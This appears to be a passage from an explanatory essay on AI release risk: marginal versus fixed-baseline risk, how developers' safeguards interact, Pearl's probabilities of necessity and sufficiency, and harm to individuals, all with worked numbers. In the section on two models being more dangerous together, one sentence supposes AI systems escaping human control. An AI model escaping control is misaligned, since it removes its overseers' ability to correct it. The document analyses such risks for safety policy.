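Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. An analyst can give two AI models the same tests without knowing how many attackers exist. If the number of attempts and the damage per success would be the same with either model, those unknown quantities cancel when the analyst divides one risk by the other.

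Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but argue that comparisons with competitors rest on doubtful assumptions. For misuse, these comparisons assume that attackers know about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose only 20% of attackers know about B's model and can use it, while everyone knows about A's. With only B's model available, the success rate is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 in 10,000. If A removes effective safeguards from its equally capable model, the rate rises to 3 in 10,000, so A's marginal risk is 1.6 in 10,000, or 80% of what it would be if B's model didn't exist.

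The two models may also be more dangerous together if attackers can use each for the tasks it does best. Some harms depend on the number of people exposed, not on the most dangerous model available. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw will harm more people. If each of two AI systems has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

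A developer would also have to check its competitor's capabilities and safeguards, often from the outside. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and they find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. Competitive pressure makes a developer more likely to overestimate a competitor's capabilities or miss its safeguards, and either mistake may lead the developer to conclude wrongly that its own safeguards are pointless.

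Finally, the baseline may change because of the release. If A lowers its safeguards and B responds by lowering its own, the additional harm done through B's model is also a consequence of A's decision. A's estimate should therefore compare what competitors would do under each of A's choices, rather than treat B's safeguards as fixed. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits the problem between those two companies, but a third company with weaker safeguards could set off another round of reductions.

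### Reporting two baselines

One proposal is for developers to report marginal risk against both a fixed baseline and the current alternatives. For the tenth release in the earlier example, the developer would report a risk 10% higher than after the ninth release and 159% higher than before the first. If a model matched a competitor's, the developer would report that the release adds nothing to what attackers can already do, and also how much more attackers can do now than without AI.

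The two figures measure increases over different baselines, so a framework has to specify how to act on each. A small increase over current alternatives might justify weaker safeguards for one model. If the increase over the fixed baseline is large, governments would have reason to act, or companies to agree on a common limit, because no developer can reduce the total increase alone.

A fixed baseline will become harder to estimate over time. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools requires people to work as they would have worked then, and eventually few volunteers will be used to working without AI. Attackers and defences will also have changed for other reasons. An analyst could instead measure each model against the previous one and combine the increases, but errors would accumulate. If ten successive increases in risk were each reported as 10% but were really 12%, the final risk would be 3.1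 times the original, not 2.6 times.

### Was access necessary?

A marginal risk is an average over many cases. After an attack, people usually want to know whether that particular attack would have happened without the AI model. Pearl defines two probabilities for questions about individual cases:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without access, given that the attacker had access and the harm did occur.
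- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the harm would have occurred with access, given that the attacker had no access and the harm did not occur.

A trial cannot measure either one directly, because no one can observe the same attempt both with and without access. Tian and Pearl (2000) derived bounds on both in *Probabilities of causation*.

This example uses the same success rates, 3 in 10,000 with access and 1 in 10,000 without, and assumes that nothing confounds them. Each attempt is one of four types, depending on whether it would succeed with access and whether it would succeed without it. The table shows the two extreme ways of dividing 10,000 attempts among the types that fit these rates.

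| Type of attempt | Access never prevents a success | Access prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 1 | 0 |
| Succeeds only with access | 2 | 3 |
| Succeeds only without access | 0 | 1 |
| Fails either way | 9,997 | 9,996 |

Access can prevent a success if, for example, an attacker follows a model's bad advice. In both columns, three attempts would succeed with access. Access is necessary for two of them in the first column and for all three in the second, so the probability of necessity is at least

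(0.0003 − 0.0001) / 0.0003 = 2/3

Without access, 9,999 attempts would fail. Access would make two of these succeed in the first column and three in the second. The probability of sufficiency is therefore between about 2 and 3 in 10,000.

If an attacker with access to the model succeeds, the model probably made the difference, but giving one more attacker access will almost certainly not lead to a successful attack. A court deciding liability needs the probability that the model made the difference, while a developer deciding whether to release the model needs the marginal risk and the expected number of attempts. At a million attempts a year, giving everyone access would add 200 successful attacks a year.

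Confounding can greatly reduce the probability of necessity. Suppose the same success rates come from records of attackers who chose for themselves whether to use the model, and the more skilled ones did. If those attackers would have succeeded 2.6 times in 10,000 without the model, the lower limit on that probability is only (3 − 2.6) / 3, or 13%.

The result also depends on the baseline. For the two-thirds figure, the baseline is having no suitable model. If an equally capable model was available and the attacker would have switched to it, the probability that this particular model was necessary is zero.

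### Harm to individuals

Under a common definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This implies that neither company in the two-model example harms the victim of an attack, because the attacker would otherwise have used the other model, but few people would accept that conclusion.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar case in law. A worker works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, particularly a company that recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor had none.

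Researchers also disagree about whether harm to individuals should affect policy when the totals are the same. Both columns of the table imply two additional successful attacks per 10,000 attempts, but in the second, access causes three attacks to succeed that would have failed and prevents one that would have succeeded. A regulator who thinks causing an attack is twice as bad as failing to prevent one would score the first column as 2 × 2 = 4 and the second as 3 × 2 − 1 = 5.

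Scott Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that such differences matter in medicine. Two treatments with the same average benefit may harm different numbers of patients, and combining trials with records of patients' own choices can sometimes reveal this. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reply that a good decision requires only the probability of each outcome under each treatment. By their reasoning, the regulator should ignore the difference between the columns, which no trial of access could detect.

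Dawid and Senn's position seems more practical for deciding whether to release an AI model. The regulator usually can't identify the people whom a release would harm or protect, and a rule that depended on how many were in each group would require a number nobody can measure. The choice also makes little difference in this example. Only 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds without access, so access can prevent at most 1 success per 10,000 attempts, and the regulator's score must lie between 4 and 5.

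The range is much wider for common attacks. If phishing succeeded in 10% of attempts without AI and 12% with it, AI could be causing success in 2% to 12% of attempts and preventing it in up to 10%.
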